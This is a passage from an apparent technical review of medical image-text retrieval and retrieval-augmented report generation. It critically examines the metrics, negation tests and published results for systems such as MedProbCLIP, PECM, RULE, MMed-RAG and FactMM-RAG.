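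Liang and colleagues also report how often the results had the same normal or abnormal label as the query. Their "precision" for the first ten image-to-text results is 100%, but for the first result alone it is 95.8% after fine-tuning. Both figures can't be right if precision is the share of results with the right label, because all ten results can be correct only if the first one is. The figures make sense if a query counted as a success when at least one of its ten results was correct. With two equally common labels, choosing results at random would then succeed 99.9% of the time.

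Emphasizing two categories could also harm retrieval. The category loss has more than four times the weight of the contrastive loss, and it pulls a broken rib, a collapsed lung and pneumonia together because all three are abnormal. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that two labels simplify the findings, but they did not test whether the fine-tuned model still distinguishes between diseases.

### Two ways to represent uncertainty

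Elallaf and colleagues designed MedProbCLIP for cases where several reports fit an image. For each entry of an embedding, the encoder gives a mean μ and a variance σ², which together describe a bell curve. The distance between an image v and a text t adds up over all D entries:

$$d(v,t)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left[\frac{(\mu_{v,k}-\mu_{t,k})^2}{\sigma_{v,k}^2+\sigma_{t,k}^2}+\log\left(\sigma_{v,k}^2+\sigma_{t,k}^2\right)\right]$$

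A larger variance makes the fraction smaller, so a gap between the two means matters less. But it also makes the logarithm larger, so the encoder cannot bring everything close together by being uncertain about everything. The distance for a single entry shows the effect:

| Gap between the means | Combined variance 0.25 | Combined variance 1 | Combined variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.67 | 0.005 | 0.69 |
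| 1 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

A small variance gives the shortest distance when the means are close, and a moderate variance does when they are further apart. Training can therefore lead the encoder to produce narrow curves for clear cases and wider curves for ambiguous ones.

Elallaf and colleagues trained MedProbCLIP and three other models on MIMIC-CXR with the same encoders. One of the three, PCME++, uses probability distributions, as MedProbCLIP does. Another, CXR-CLIP, uses ordinary embeddings but, like MedProbCLIP, learns from two views of the chest and two sections of the report at once.

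| Model | Image-to-text R@1 | Image-to-text R@10 | Text-to-image R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCME++ | 12.5% | 40.6% | 11.8% |
| CLIP | 14.3% | 44.3% | 14.2% |
| CXR-CLIP | 17.1% | 55.0% | 16.9% |
| MedProbCLIP | 21.0% | 58.9% | 20.0% |

MedProbCLIP's R@1 was 3.9 points higher than CXR-CLIP's in image-to-text search. Using probability distributions does not guarantee an improvement, because PCME++ also uses them and did worse than CLIP. They seem to help when combined with several views and report sections, but Elallaf and colleagues did not test this by removing parts of MedProbCLIP one at a time.

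Another test let each model skip the queries it was least sure about and measured the errors on the rest. MedProbCLIP had the lowest or second-lowest error at every K. Skipping queries could be useful in a medical system, which could then return no report instead of a doubtful one. However, the test counted every report except the patient's own as an error, so it does not show how often the model was confident about a medically wrong report.

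Gowda and colleagues represent confidence by comparing parts of the image with parts of the report. Their system, PECM, makes 26 embeddings ("prototypes") of each image, one for the whole image and 25 for regions of it. It divides the report into 25 groups of sentences and adds an embedding of the full text. The confidence score is a weighted average of the similarities between corresponding prototypes:

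$$c=\frac{1}{26}\sum_{k=1}^{26}w_k\cos(z_k^{\text{image}},z_k^{\text{report}})$$

Here the z's are the prototypes and $w_k$ is a learned weight. PECM multiplies the overall image-report similarity by c and sorts the reports again. On MIMIC-CXR, its R@1 was 28.9% in image-to-text search and 32.4% in text-to-image search, compared with 20.7% and 23.0% for CXR-CLIP. CXR-CLIP scored 17.1% in the MedProbCLIP experiments, so the two test set-ups differ, and PECM's 28.9% does not prove that it is better than MedProbCLIP.

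PECM's score may not measure confidence, for several reasons. The formula pairs the tenth image region with the tenth group of sentences, although radiologists do not describe a chest in that order. The score is also just a second measure of similarity, and Gowda and colleagues did not test whether low scores predict errors.

PECM's ablations raise further doubts. One version was trained only with a loss that compares an image's prototypes with each other and a report's prototypes with each other. Nothing in this loss connects images to reports, yet Recall@5 was 48.5%, compared with 36.6% for the baseline. The loss's stated purpose is to keep prototypes distinct, but the printed formula rewards them for being alike. PECM's retrieval scores may be sound, but the ablations don't show what produces them.

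### Exact matches and clinically useful matches

Recall@K counts only the patient's own report as correct, so it can make a useful retriever look poor. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports describe an X-ray equally well, and an encoder always ranks those 50 first in random order. All of its top ten results would be medically correct, but its R@1 would be 2% and its R@10 would be 20%.

BiomedCLIP's low scores on reports could therefore be partly due to the measure. In *CXR-Retrieve*, Erez, Kimhi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by judging results by their findings. They searched 5,159 MIMIC-CXR images with short queries such as "Edema" or "Edema and consolidation", and counted an image as correct if its labels included every finding in the query. The table gives the share of correct images among the first five retrieved.

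| Encoder | One finding (10 queries) | Two findings (45 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.0% | 2.7% |
| BiomedCLIP | 22.0% | 5.3% |
| CXR-CLIP | 50.0% | 11.1% |
| CXR-CLIP, fine-tuned on labels | 48.0% | 19.6% |

Each encoder returned 50 images for the ten single-finding queries. BiomedCLIP got 11 correct and CLIP got 12, which is a tie with so few queries. CXR-CLIP, which was trained on MIMIC-CXR reports, got 25 correct, so strict scoring alone does not explain BiomedCLIP's weakness on hospital data. Searches for two findings were harder for every encoder, partly because half of the pairs had fewer than 50 correct images in the collection.

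Exact-match scoring can also hide dangerous errors. If a patient has a collapsed left lung, a report of a collapsed right lung and a report of a sprained ankle each count as one miss. The wrong-lung report is more dangerous because a doctor or a second model could easily mistake it for the correct one. Recall@5 also counts a search as a success if the correct report comes fifth, even if the four above it describe other diseases. A generator given all five would then receive four wrong reports.

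A retrieved report can also fit the disease but not the patient's history. In *Spatio-Temporal and Clinical Conditioning for Fine-Grained Radiology Report Retrieval*, Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi (2026) note that retrieval systems often return sentences about earlier examinations when the patient has had none. They also criticise the usual practice of retrieving one whole report, since there may be no stored report that fits the new patient exactly. Their system, STAR3, instead retrieves a sentence for each relevant region of the chest, using the previous X-ray and the doctor's reason for ordering the examination.

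Measures based on findings give a fuller picture, but they vary in strictness. *RadEval* (2025) defines Precision@K as the share of the first K reports that have at least one label in common with the query. It also describes nDCG@K, which gives more credit for reports that share more labels and for ranking them higher. Suppose that an X-ray shows fluid and a collapsed lung, the first report mentions only fluid, and the second mentions both. Precision@2 is 100%. For nDCG@2, each report's number of shared labels is divided by log₂(rank + 1), and the total is compared with that of the best possible order:

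$$\text{nDCG@2}=\frac{1/\log_2 2+2/\log_2 3}{2/\log_2 2+1/\log_2 3}\approx 0.86$$

The lower score reflects the incomplete report ranked first, but neither measure penalizes false statements. If that report also described a tumour the patient does not have, both scores would stay the same. Erez and colleagues separately count one kind of contradiction, images that show a finding the query excluded.

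The definition of a correct result can even vary within one study. For image-to-report search, *RadIR* (2025) counts only the image's original report as correct, but for image-to-image search it counts any image with a similarity above 0.9. Label-based scores also depend on what the labels record. CheXbert labels don't record which side a finding is on, so a report of fluid on the left counts as a perfect match for an X-ray with fluid on the right.

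## Tests of negation, everyday wording and long text

An encoder can fail on hospital reports because of the images, the text or both. Researchers isolate the effect of the text by keeping the image the same and changing the words.

### Why negation is hard

The main message of a radiology report is often that something is absent. Ko and Park (2025), in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, counted the most frequent reports in the MIMIC-CXR training data. "No acute cardiopulmonary process" was the most common, with 15,829 copies, and the next four also began with "No".

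The word "no" reverses a statement but leaves its other words unchanged. "No pneumothorax. Large pleural effusion." and "No pleural effusion. Large pneumothorax." describe different patients with the same five words. An encoder that ignored word order would give them identical embeddings. Contrastive training does little to prevent this, because a random batch of captions rarely contains a sentence and its exact opposite. The encoder can usually match an image to the right caption using only the things the caption names.

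### Two-option questions

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested two medical encoders on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. Each zero-shot classification question offered two sentences, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the control task, one option was "This image shows Lung Opacity" and the other named a different finding, such as atelectasis. In the negation task, the other option was "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Each task had 690 questions.

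BiomedCLIP's accuracy was 15.8 points lower on the negation task than on the control task, and that of CONCH, an encoder for tissue images, was 33.2 points lower. With perfect control scores, BiomedCLIP would have reached only 84.2% on the negation task and CONCH 66.8%, so their real scores were probably closer to chance.

The test covers a single finding, and CONCH was not built for X-rays. The two tasks also differ in more than negation. In the control task, the encoder picks which of two findings fits better, while in the negation task it judges whether one finding is present. An encoder that handled "not" correctly could still do worse on the negation task if the opacity was faint.

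Tests on everyday photographs give clearer evidence. On one set of four-option questions, OpenAI's CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer was affirmative and 3% when it was a negation. Guessing would give 25%, so CLIP was systematically choosing wrong answers to the negation questions. Larger versions of CLIP did no better. For a photograph of a person, the false statement "This image does not include a person" has an embedding closer to the image's than the true statement "This image does not include a motorbike", because it names something visible.

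Alhamoud and colleagues then retrained CLIP on about 10 million web images, using a language model to add mentions of absent objects to the captions. The table shows results on COCO, a set of everyday photographs.

| Retraining data | R@5, ordinary queries | R@5, negated queries | Four-option accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
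| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on negated captions raised recall on negated queries by 9.8 points, but training on the original captions alone raised it by 6.5, so only about 3 points came from the negation. The multiple-choice questions improved accuracy further but made retrieval worse. Alhamoud and colleagues did not retrain a medical encoder, so these results do not show how much BiomedCLIP would gain.

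### The same meaning with and without "no"

Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, tested the effect of negation while keeping the meaning constant. They wrote 6,965 pairs of four-option questions about MIMIC-CXR X-rays. One version of each question used negations such as "no cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), and the other used positive equivalents, such as "normal heart size", chosen with two radiologists. All seven medical encoders tested, including BiomedCLIP and PMC-CLIP, were less accurate on the negated version.

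This is stronger evidence than the two-option test because the image, findings and correct answer are the same in both versions. In the negated version, all four options name the same three conditions and differ only in which ones are absent. In the positive version, the options use different words, so an encoder can tell them apart even if it ignores "no". Some positive phrases, such as "aerated alveoli" for "no pneumonia", are probably rare in real reports. That should make the positive version harder, so the test may understate the problem.

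Abbasi and colleagues also developed a training method to address this problem. They measured how much each layer of CLIP's text encoder contributes to distinguishing "severe edema" from "no edema". The first four layers contributed most, so the training changed them more than the others. For CLIP, this reduced the gap between positive and negated questions from 15.4 points to 2.8.

On a separate set of captions with negations, retraining raised CLIP's R@1 from 23.5% to 49.5% and BiomedCLIP's from 41.2% to 46.8%. The same procedure produced both the training and test captions, so the gains could be smaller on real reports. Ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP's R@1 to 34.6%, but it left out the multiple-choice examples used in the full method, so the comparison cannot show how much the choice of layers helped.

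A much smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) retrained the text encoder of CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, on opposite statements about pleural effusion. Retrieval improved by nearly 15% for negated prompts and worsened slightly for positive ones, but the test had only 70 images.

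### Searches that exclude a finding

The chest X-ray search test by Erez and colleagues also included 90 queries of the form "Edema and no consolidation". An image counted as correct if it had the first finding and its report did not confirm the second. The table gives shares of the first five results. The last column is the share of images with the first finding, the sum of the two columns before it.

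| Encoder | Correct, "A and no B" | Showed both A and B | Showed A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 15.1% | 2.2% | 17.3% |
| BiomedCLIP | 16.2% | 4.9% | 21.1% |
| CXR-CLIP | 20.0% | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| CXR-CLIP, fine-tuned | 42.0% | 1.6% | 43.6% |

Negation explains little of BiomedCLIP's low score on searches for "A and no B". It found A about as often as in one-finding searches (22.0%), and only 4.9% of its results showed both A and B. Most of its errors were images without A. Adding "and no B" affected CXR-CLIP more, reducing its success at finding A from 50.0% to 22.7%.

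Fine-tuning CXR-CLIP on short, query-like captions largely corrected this. With the ordinary contrastive loss, these captions alone raised the share of correct results from 20.0% to 35.5%. A loss that pulls compatible image-text pairs together and pushes contradictory ones apart added another 6.5 points, bringing the share to 42.0%.

These failures affect doctors who type a query. They can also affect systems that search only with X-rays, because those systems still have to interpret phrases such as "no consolidation" in the stored reports.

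### Negation when the query is an image

The test closest to this situation is CXR-Align, by Ko and Park. For each abnormal X-ray, they took the real report, removed one finding and, in one version, inserted a sentence denying it. The encoder had to prefer the real report to the altered one, with a 50% chance of guessing right. These are the results on MIMIC-CXR:

| Encoder | Finding denied | Finding left out |
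|---|---|---|
| BioViL | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| CXR-CLIP | 78.3% | 73.6% |
| CLIP trained on MIMIC-CXR | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Same, with negated reports in training | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| Ko and Park's full method | 96.5% | 80.1% |

Without special training, even the best of these encoders erred in more than a fifth of cases by selecting a report that denied a visible finding. A retriever with this weakness could give the generator a report that contradicts the X-ray.

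The 97.3% probably overstates the improvement. Ko and Park suspect that the encoder learned to recognise the inserted sentences, which can look unnatural. If it had become better at matching findings to images, it should also have done better when a finding was left out, but its score in those cases fell slightly. The full method, which also treats similar reports as partly correct, improved both scores. Ko and Park did not test BiomedCLIP, PMC-CLIP or MONET.

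In another test, encoders had to match a normal X-ray to the one normal report among 2,999 abnormal ones. CXR-CLIP succeeded in 0.7% of searches. A standard CLIP-type model trained with 130,000 additional normal cases succeeded in 84.3%. Ordinary training on enough normal examples therefore worked for normal X-rays, without any special treatment of negation. The journal figures used to train BiomedCLIP probably include few normal examples.

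Image-to-image search ranks reports by their attached X-rays without using the text encoder, so negation, wording and length cannot affect the ranking.

The generator still has to read the reports correctly, and it cannot be relied on to correct the retriever's mistakes. LLaVA, a model that writes answers, handled negation much better than CLIP in the tests on everyday photographs, possibly because its language model had seen many negations. But medical models of this type also make negation errors. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) reports average contradiction rates of 65% to 71% for edema, consolidation and pleural effusion in one group of tests. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found that rewording a question about a chest X-ray changed the answers of nine models 3% to 37% of the time.

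### Expert and everyday wording

Replacing technical terms with everyday ones has much less effect than negation. *MedLayBench-V* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) pairs 79,789 radiology figures from PubMed Central with both their original captions and plain-language versions. Software identified the medical concepts in each caption and looked up everyday equivalents in MedlinePlus, a US government health site for the public. A language model then turned the result into fluent text, with instructions to keep to the original facts. Two radiologists and a lay reader checked 100 pairs and rated their factual correctness 4.86 out of 5 on average.

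The table gives R@1 on the 9,927 test pairs, where chance is 0.01%.

| Encoder | Image-to-text, expert | Image-to-text, everyday | Text-to-image, expert | Text-to-image, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| BMC-CLIP | 22.7% | 22.4% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| PMC-CLIP | 29.0% | 28.4% | 30.9% | 30.2% |
| BiomedCLIP | 31.1% | 30.7% | 32.5% | 32.1% |

In image-to-text search, everyday wording lowered BiomedCLIP's score by 0.36 points, or about 36 images. The retrieval results do not support Jang and colleagues' conclusion that medical models are "overfitted to the professional register", and the researchers acknowledge that the task may have been too easy to reveal a gap.

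The plain-language captions are also more detailed than a patient's query would be. Their sentences are longer than the originals, and one caption still contains "avascular necrosis (AVN)" and mentions a green arrow. When the language model rewrote captions freely, it replaced specific terms with vague ones, such as "lung problem" for "pneumothorax", and invented details. BiomedCLIP's image-to-text R@1 then fell to 5.3%. Everyday words do little harm if they keep the information, but a patient's short, vague query could still fail.

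Everyday wording hardly matters for a system that searches hospital reports with an image, because radiologists write the reports. The difference between journal captions and ordinary hospital notes is more relevant. *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Model Encoders for Image-Text Retrieval* describes private hospital reports as noisier and more abbreviated than public ones, and often limited to the Impression. Jang and colleagues did not test that kind of text. For tissue images, *PathLang* (2026) separately measures the effects of synonyms, paraphrases, prompt length and reporting style.

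### Text beyond the token limit

The median caption in the BIOMEDICA collection has 64 tokens, according to *BIOMEDICA* (2025), so most captions fit within CLIP's 77-token limit. But some are so long that this limit discards 55% of all caption tokens in the six-million-figure subset used by Sun and colleagues, compared with 2.2% for a 512-token limit.

Cutting off a report is especially harmful because the conclusion, called the Impression, usually comes last. An average MIMIC-CXR report of 145 words has very roughly 200 tokens. A 77-token encoder would process the patient's history and perhaps the start of the findings, but not the Impression. An average report would fit within BiomedCLIP's 256-token limit, though the longest ones would not.

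Sun and colleagues trained three versions of BMC-LongCLIP that differed only in their token limit. They tested image-to-text search on the journal captions and MIMIC-CXR reports described earlier, 1,000 of each.

| Token limit | Captions R@1 | Captions R@10 | Reports R@1 | Reports R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 42.5% | 70.8% | 0.7% | 7.3% |
| 154 | 48.8% | 76.8% | 1.4% | 9.3% |
| 512 | 71.2% | 89.9% | 1.4% | 9.8% |

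The longer token limit raised R@1 on captions by almost 29 points but yielded only seven more correct reports out of 1,000. Truncation is therefore not the main reason these encoders fail on hospital reports. BiomedCLIP, with half the token limit, did slightly better on captions than the 512-token version (73.3%), so the token limit is not decisive for captions either.

Doubling the batch size to about 16,000 raised R@1 on reports from 1.4% to 2.5%, a larger gain than the increase from 154 to 512 tokens gave. But it lowered average zero-shot accuracy from 50.2% to 40.8%. Training on one million captions enriched with details from the articles recovered most of the lost accuracy, and R@1 on reports reached 3.0%. A language model had removed any details that were not visible in the image from these captions.

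Developers can also adapt an existing encoder to longer text. *Long-CLIP* (2024) raised CLIP's limit to 248 tokens by keeping the encoder's first 20 position markers and stretching the other 57 to four times their length. *Increasing Textual Context Size Boosts Medical Image-Text Matching* (2023) describes reading a long caption in overlapping windows and averaging the results. Averaging could dilute a finding that appears in only one sentence. *β-CLIP* (2025) cites evidence that training on long captions improves searches with long text but worsens those with short text. That trade-off matters less if the queries are images and the stored texts are full reports.

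Even when the query is an image, the text encoder still has to embed the stored reports, so long ones are truncated. The generator may then receive a complete report that the retriever selected using only its opening lines. A hospital could instead embed the Impression separately, which would keep the conclusion without requiring a new encoder. However, thousands of normal examinations would then have identical embeddings, so the search could not distinguish them.

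## Experiments on generating answers from retrieved reports

A generator can still answer correctly when the retriever is poor, because it also receives the patient's image and may ignore a report that doesn't fit. But the generator may also copy a wrong report and miss a question it would have answered correctly from the image alone. Several studies have therefore tested complete systems with and without retrieval.

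### One X-ray from search to answer

Suppose an X-ray shows a little fluid around the left lung, and a doctor asks whether there is a pleural effusion. The system embeds the X-ray, searches the report collection, chooses how many reports to keep, adds them to the prompt and generates an answer, and each step can introduce an error.

| Step | Possible error | Can a later step correct it? |
|---|---|---|
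| Embed the X-ray | Shrinking the image hides the fluid | Yes, if the generator's own image encoder picks up the fluid |
| Search the collection | Reports of normal lungs rank above reports of fluid | Partly: a re-ranker can reorder the results but cannot add a report that the search missed |
| Choose how many reports to keep | Wrong reports stay, or the one that fits drops out | Partly: the generator can ignore a wrong report but never sees a discarded one |
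| Add the reports to the prompt | The generator takes another patient's details for this patient's | Only if the generator notices that they do not match the image |
| Generate the answer | The generator copies a wrong report or misreads a right one | No, unless a doctor or a separate program checks the answer |

If the search fails, only the generator can correct for it, and only by relying on the image over the reports. The prompt does not always make this easy. In *RULE*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give the generator a "reference report" and ask it to answer "based on the image and report", but their prompt does not mention that the report describes another patient.

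### RULE: fewer wrong reports and less trust in them

RULE answers questions about medical images with LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. Its retriever is a CLIP-type model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and a text encoder trained on clinical notes, not one of the three encoders built from journal figures. Xia and colleagues trained the retriever on reports from the same datasets they used for testing. They used GPT-4 to turn the test reports into yes/no questions, such as whether the patient has a lung nodule.

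Simply adding retrieved reports raised accuracy slightly on IU-Xray, a public set of chest X-rays from Indiana University, and on Harvard-FairVLMed, a set of eye images, but lowered it by more than eight points on MIMIC-CXR. Xia and colleagues also give the share of errors on questions that the model had answered correctly without reports. If these shares come from the same runs as the accuracies, we can calculate how many answers went from right to wrong when reports were added, and how many went from wrong to right.

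| Share of all questions | IU-Xray | Eye images | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without reports | 75.5% | 63.0% | 75.8% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 10.8% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 12.5% | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Right with reports | 77.2% | 66.2% | 67.4% |

On IU-Xray, retrieval changed almost a quarter of the answers but raised the score by only 1.7 points. A generator may therefore be using the reports even when retrieval barely changes its score. Xia and colleagues think plain retrieval gave unstable results because a limited number of reports cannot cover the fine details of an image.

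RULE's first remedy is to choose the number of reports, k, by a statistical test. The designer sets a maximum acceptable error rate α and measures the error rate R for each candidate k on n validation questions. For an R below α, the test calculates

$$p_k=\exp\left(-n\left[R\log\frac{R}{\alpha}+(1-R)\log\frac{1-R}{1-\alpha}\right]\right)$$

This is an upper limit on the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were α. RULE takes the smaller of this limit and a similar one based on the binomial distribution, and accepts k if the result is low enough. With several candidate values of k, the cut-off is the total risk the designer will tolerate divided by the number of candidates.

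Suppose there are 1,000 questions, five candidate values of k, a maximum error rate of 25% and a tolerated risk of 5%. The cut-off for p is then 5% divided by five, or 0.01. A k with 20% errors has a p of at most 0.0009 and passes. A k with 23% errors could easily be below the maximum by luck, so it fails: the formula gives 0.34, and the binomial limit is also far above 0.01.

The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to any one patient, and it requires new questions to resemble the validation questions. A hospital with different patients or reports would have to repeat the test. The method also assumes independent questions, but the MIMIC-CXR test set has about five questions per image. If the validation set is similar, the effective number of questions is smaller than n.

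The second remedy changes the generator. Xia and colleagues collected 1,106 to 2,259 training questions per dataset that the model answered correctly alone but incorrectly with reports. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. For a right answer $y_w$ and a wrong answer $y_l$ to the same input x, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

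Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is that probability before this training, and β is a constant. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.63.

| System | IU-Xray | Eye images | MIMIC-CXR |
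|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.5% | 63.0% | 75.8% |
| Plain retrieval | 77.2% | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| With the number of reports chosen by the test | 78.6% | 80.6% | 76.5% |
| Plain retrieval with preference training | 84.1% | 84.8% | 80.1% |
| Full RULE | 87.8% | 87.1% | 83.9% |

On MIMIC-CXR, choosing the number of reports only restored accuracy to about its level without retrieval. Preference training raised accuracy further, but it also gave the model practice on questions of the same type and from the same dataset as the test. The experiment didn't include a model with equal practice and no reports, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on retrieval.

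The baseline may also be too weak. LLaVA-Med scored 81.6% on MIMIC-CXR without retrieval when it used beam search, which compares several possible answers as it generates them. Full RULE scored only 2.4 points higher, though its lead was larger on the eye images (6 points) and IU-Xray (11 points).

### MMed-RAG and the part BiomedCLIP plays

*MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extended RULE to more types of image. It uses BiomedCLIP, fine-tuned on a small labelled set, only to classify each image as radiology, ophthalmology or pathology. The system then sends the image to a separate retriever for that field, which uses the same kinds of encoder as RULE's. Because BiomedCLIP does not select any of the reports that the generator reads, MMed-RAG's results are not evidence that BiomedCLIP is a good retriever.

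BiomedCLIP is well suited to choosing which field's collection to search, because it is much better at telling types of image apart than at telling similar images apart. If it chose the wrong collection, however, no later step could correct the mistake.

MMed-RAG chooses the number of reports separately for each image. It sorts the results by similarity S and compares each with the next:

$$u_i=\log\frac{S_i}{S_{i+1}}$$

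When $u_i$ exceeds a fixed threshold, the system discards every report after the i-th. For example, with similarities of 0.42, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.28, $u_i$ is 0.02, 0.02 and 0.36, so a threshold of 0.2 would keep three reports. Because the rule detects only sudden drops in similarity, the system keeps all the reports if they fit equally badly. It also always keeps at least one report, even when the collection contains nothing useful.

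The preference training adds a check on whether the generator uses the image. Xia and colleagues replaced eye images with noisy images of other patients but kept the reports retrieved for the originals. When the model answered wrongly from the replacement image alone, adding the reports led it to the original patient's correct answer in 55% of cases, evidently because it copied the answer from the reports. MMed-RAG trains the model against such copying, and also on questions where the reports had helped or harmed its answers. This reduced the copying rate to 28%. GPT-4o, a general model without this training, copied in only 13% of cases, so the problem was partly a weakness of the chosen generator.

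| Accuracy | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR | Eye images | Tissue (Quilt-1M) | Tissue (PMC-OA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.5% | 75.8% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 59.3% |
| No retrieval, beam search | 76.9% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| RULE | 87.8% | 83.9% | 87.1% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| MMed-RAG | 89.5% | 83.6% | 87.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |

MMed-RAG improved on RULE mainly for tissue images. On chest X-rays and eye images, the two differ by less than two points. For written reports, MMed-RAG raised BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the true report, from 9.6 to 31.4 on IU-Xray and from 12.1 to 23.3 on MIMIC-CXR. ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, fell slightly on MIMIC-CXR, from 13.1 to 12.3. Standard phrases can raise a report's BLEU score, and a report can share most of its wording with the true one but still give the wrong diagnosis.

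The gains were smaller on data from other sources. On tissue images from another collection, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.9%. On eye images, BLEU rose from 17.1 to 22.6, but ROUGE-L fell from 20.1 to 15.0.

Later results have been less favourable. The MMed-RAG comparison does not independently confirm RULE's results, because it comes from largely the same team and repeats RULE's accuracies to the second decimal. A separate group, Mazor and Hope (2026), ran MMed-RAG's published code on new tasks in *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*. With the general model LLaVA as generator, MMed-RAG averaged 64% accuracy on five image classification datasets, the same as ordinary retrieval with a general-purpose retriever and fine-tuned general models. MMed-RAG's special components therefore gave it no visible advantage in this comparison, although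 the generators differed, so the result does not isolate the effect of its design.

### FactMM-RAG: a retriever trained on shared facts

RULE and MMed-RAG train their retrievers to match each image with its own report. In *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead trained a retriever to find other patients' reports with the same clinical facts. This is closer to what a hospital needs, because a new patient's report does not exist yet. (Sun, Zhao and colleagues are not the Sun and colleagues who tested BiomedCLIP on journal captions and hospital reports.)

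Their system, FactMM-RAG, uses a program called RadGraph to extract findings, body parts and the relations between them from each report. The similarity of two reports A and B is

$$s(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of extracted items and |A ∩ B| is the number they share. If one report has 10 items, the other has 8 and they share 6, the similarity is 12/18, or 0.67. Pairs above a threshold become training examples, and the retriever learns to place a patient's X-ray near another patient's matching report. This removes some false negatives, though others can remain in each batch.

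Raising the threshold improved the results at first because the pairs agreed more closely. The gains stopped beyond a certain point because a strict threshold excludes many useful pairs.

The retriever passes one report to LLaVA, which Sun and colleagues fine-tuned to write a new report from the X-ray and the retrieved text. They trained on 125,417 pairs from MIMIC-CXR and tested on 1,624 others, plus 1,000 from Stanford's CheXpert. Their main measure is an F1 score, from 0 to 1, that compares the CheXbert labels of the generated and true reports for five findings, including an enlarged heart and pleural effusion.

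| System | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA without retrieval | 0.496 | 0.371 |
| ORGan, a report generator without retrieval | 0.541 | 0.431 |
| Same retriever type, trained on patients' own reports | 0.537 | 0.454 |
| FactMM-RAG | 0.602 | 0.475 |

Training on shared facts added 6.5 points on MIMIC-CXR and 2.1 on CheXpert. The two datasets come from different hospitals, so the smaller gain is the better guide to what a new hospital could expect. On MIMIC-CXR, retrieval with the ordinary training did no better than ORGan, a good generator that uses no retrieval.

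Some of the gain may come from training towards the evaluation measure, because automatic CheXbert labels helped to select the training pairs. But Sun and colleagues found that pairs selected with RadGraph alone worked about as well, so the CheXbert labels are not essential.

The measure also misses serious errors. In one example, the true report describes fluid around both lungs, while FactMM-RAG's report mentions it only on the left. All the CheXbert labels match because they do not record the side.

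### When similar cases point to different diagnoses

FactMM-RAG uses one report. A system that retrieves several may find that they lead to different answers. Mazor and Hope studied this by giving the generator one retrieved case at a time. For each patient's image, the system found four cases, each an image with its caption or report, and the generator answered once with each. The final probability of an answer a was a weighted average:

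$$P(a)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k\,P(a\mid\text{case }k)$$

where the weight $w_k$ is larger for cases more similar to the patient's image. The collection combined PMC-OA, ROCO and MIMIC-CXR. The generators were two general models, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral, which Mazor and Hope fine-tuned for each task.

The answers often disagreed. The table shows results for Qwen2-VL with an ordinary retriever.

| Dataset | Images with conflicting answers | Accuracy when answers agreed | Accuracy when they conflicted |
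|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 3% | 86% | 40% |
| Retinal disease | 15% | 66% | 40% |
| Children's chest X-rays | 50% | 66% | 46% |
| Skin lesions | 51% | 90% | 52% |
| Eye images with 14 possible findings | 93% | 43% | 49% |

Accuracy was usually low on images with conflicting answers, but the retrieved cases were not the only cause. Without retrieval, Qwen2-VL averaged 40% on these images and 64% on the others, so many of the images with conflicting answers were already hard. The last dataset was an exception. Nearly every image in it produced a conflict, and the conflicts did not indicate difficulty.

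The remedy, called CLARE, trains the retriever to prefer cases that help the generator. During training, the correct answer is known. If the generator gives it a probability of 0.9 with case A and 0.3 with case B, the targets are 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. CLARE then adjusts the retriever so that its own weights move towards these targets. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

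$$\text{loss}=\sum_k t_k\log\frac{t_k}{w_k}$$

Here $t_k$ is the target and $w_k$ is the retriever's current weight. The loss is 0.13 if the retriever weights both cases equally and 0 if the weights match the targets. The generator does not change during this stage.

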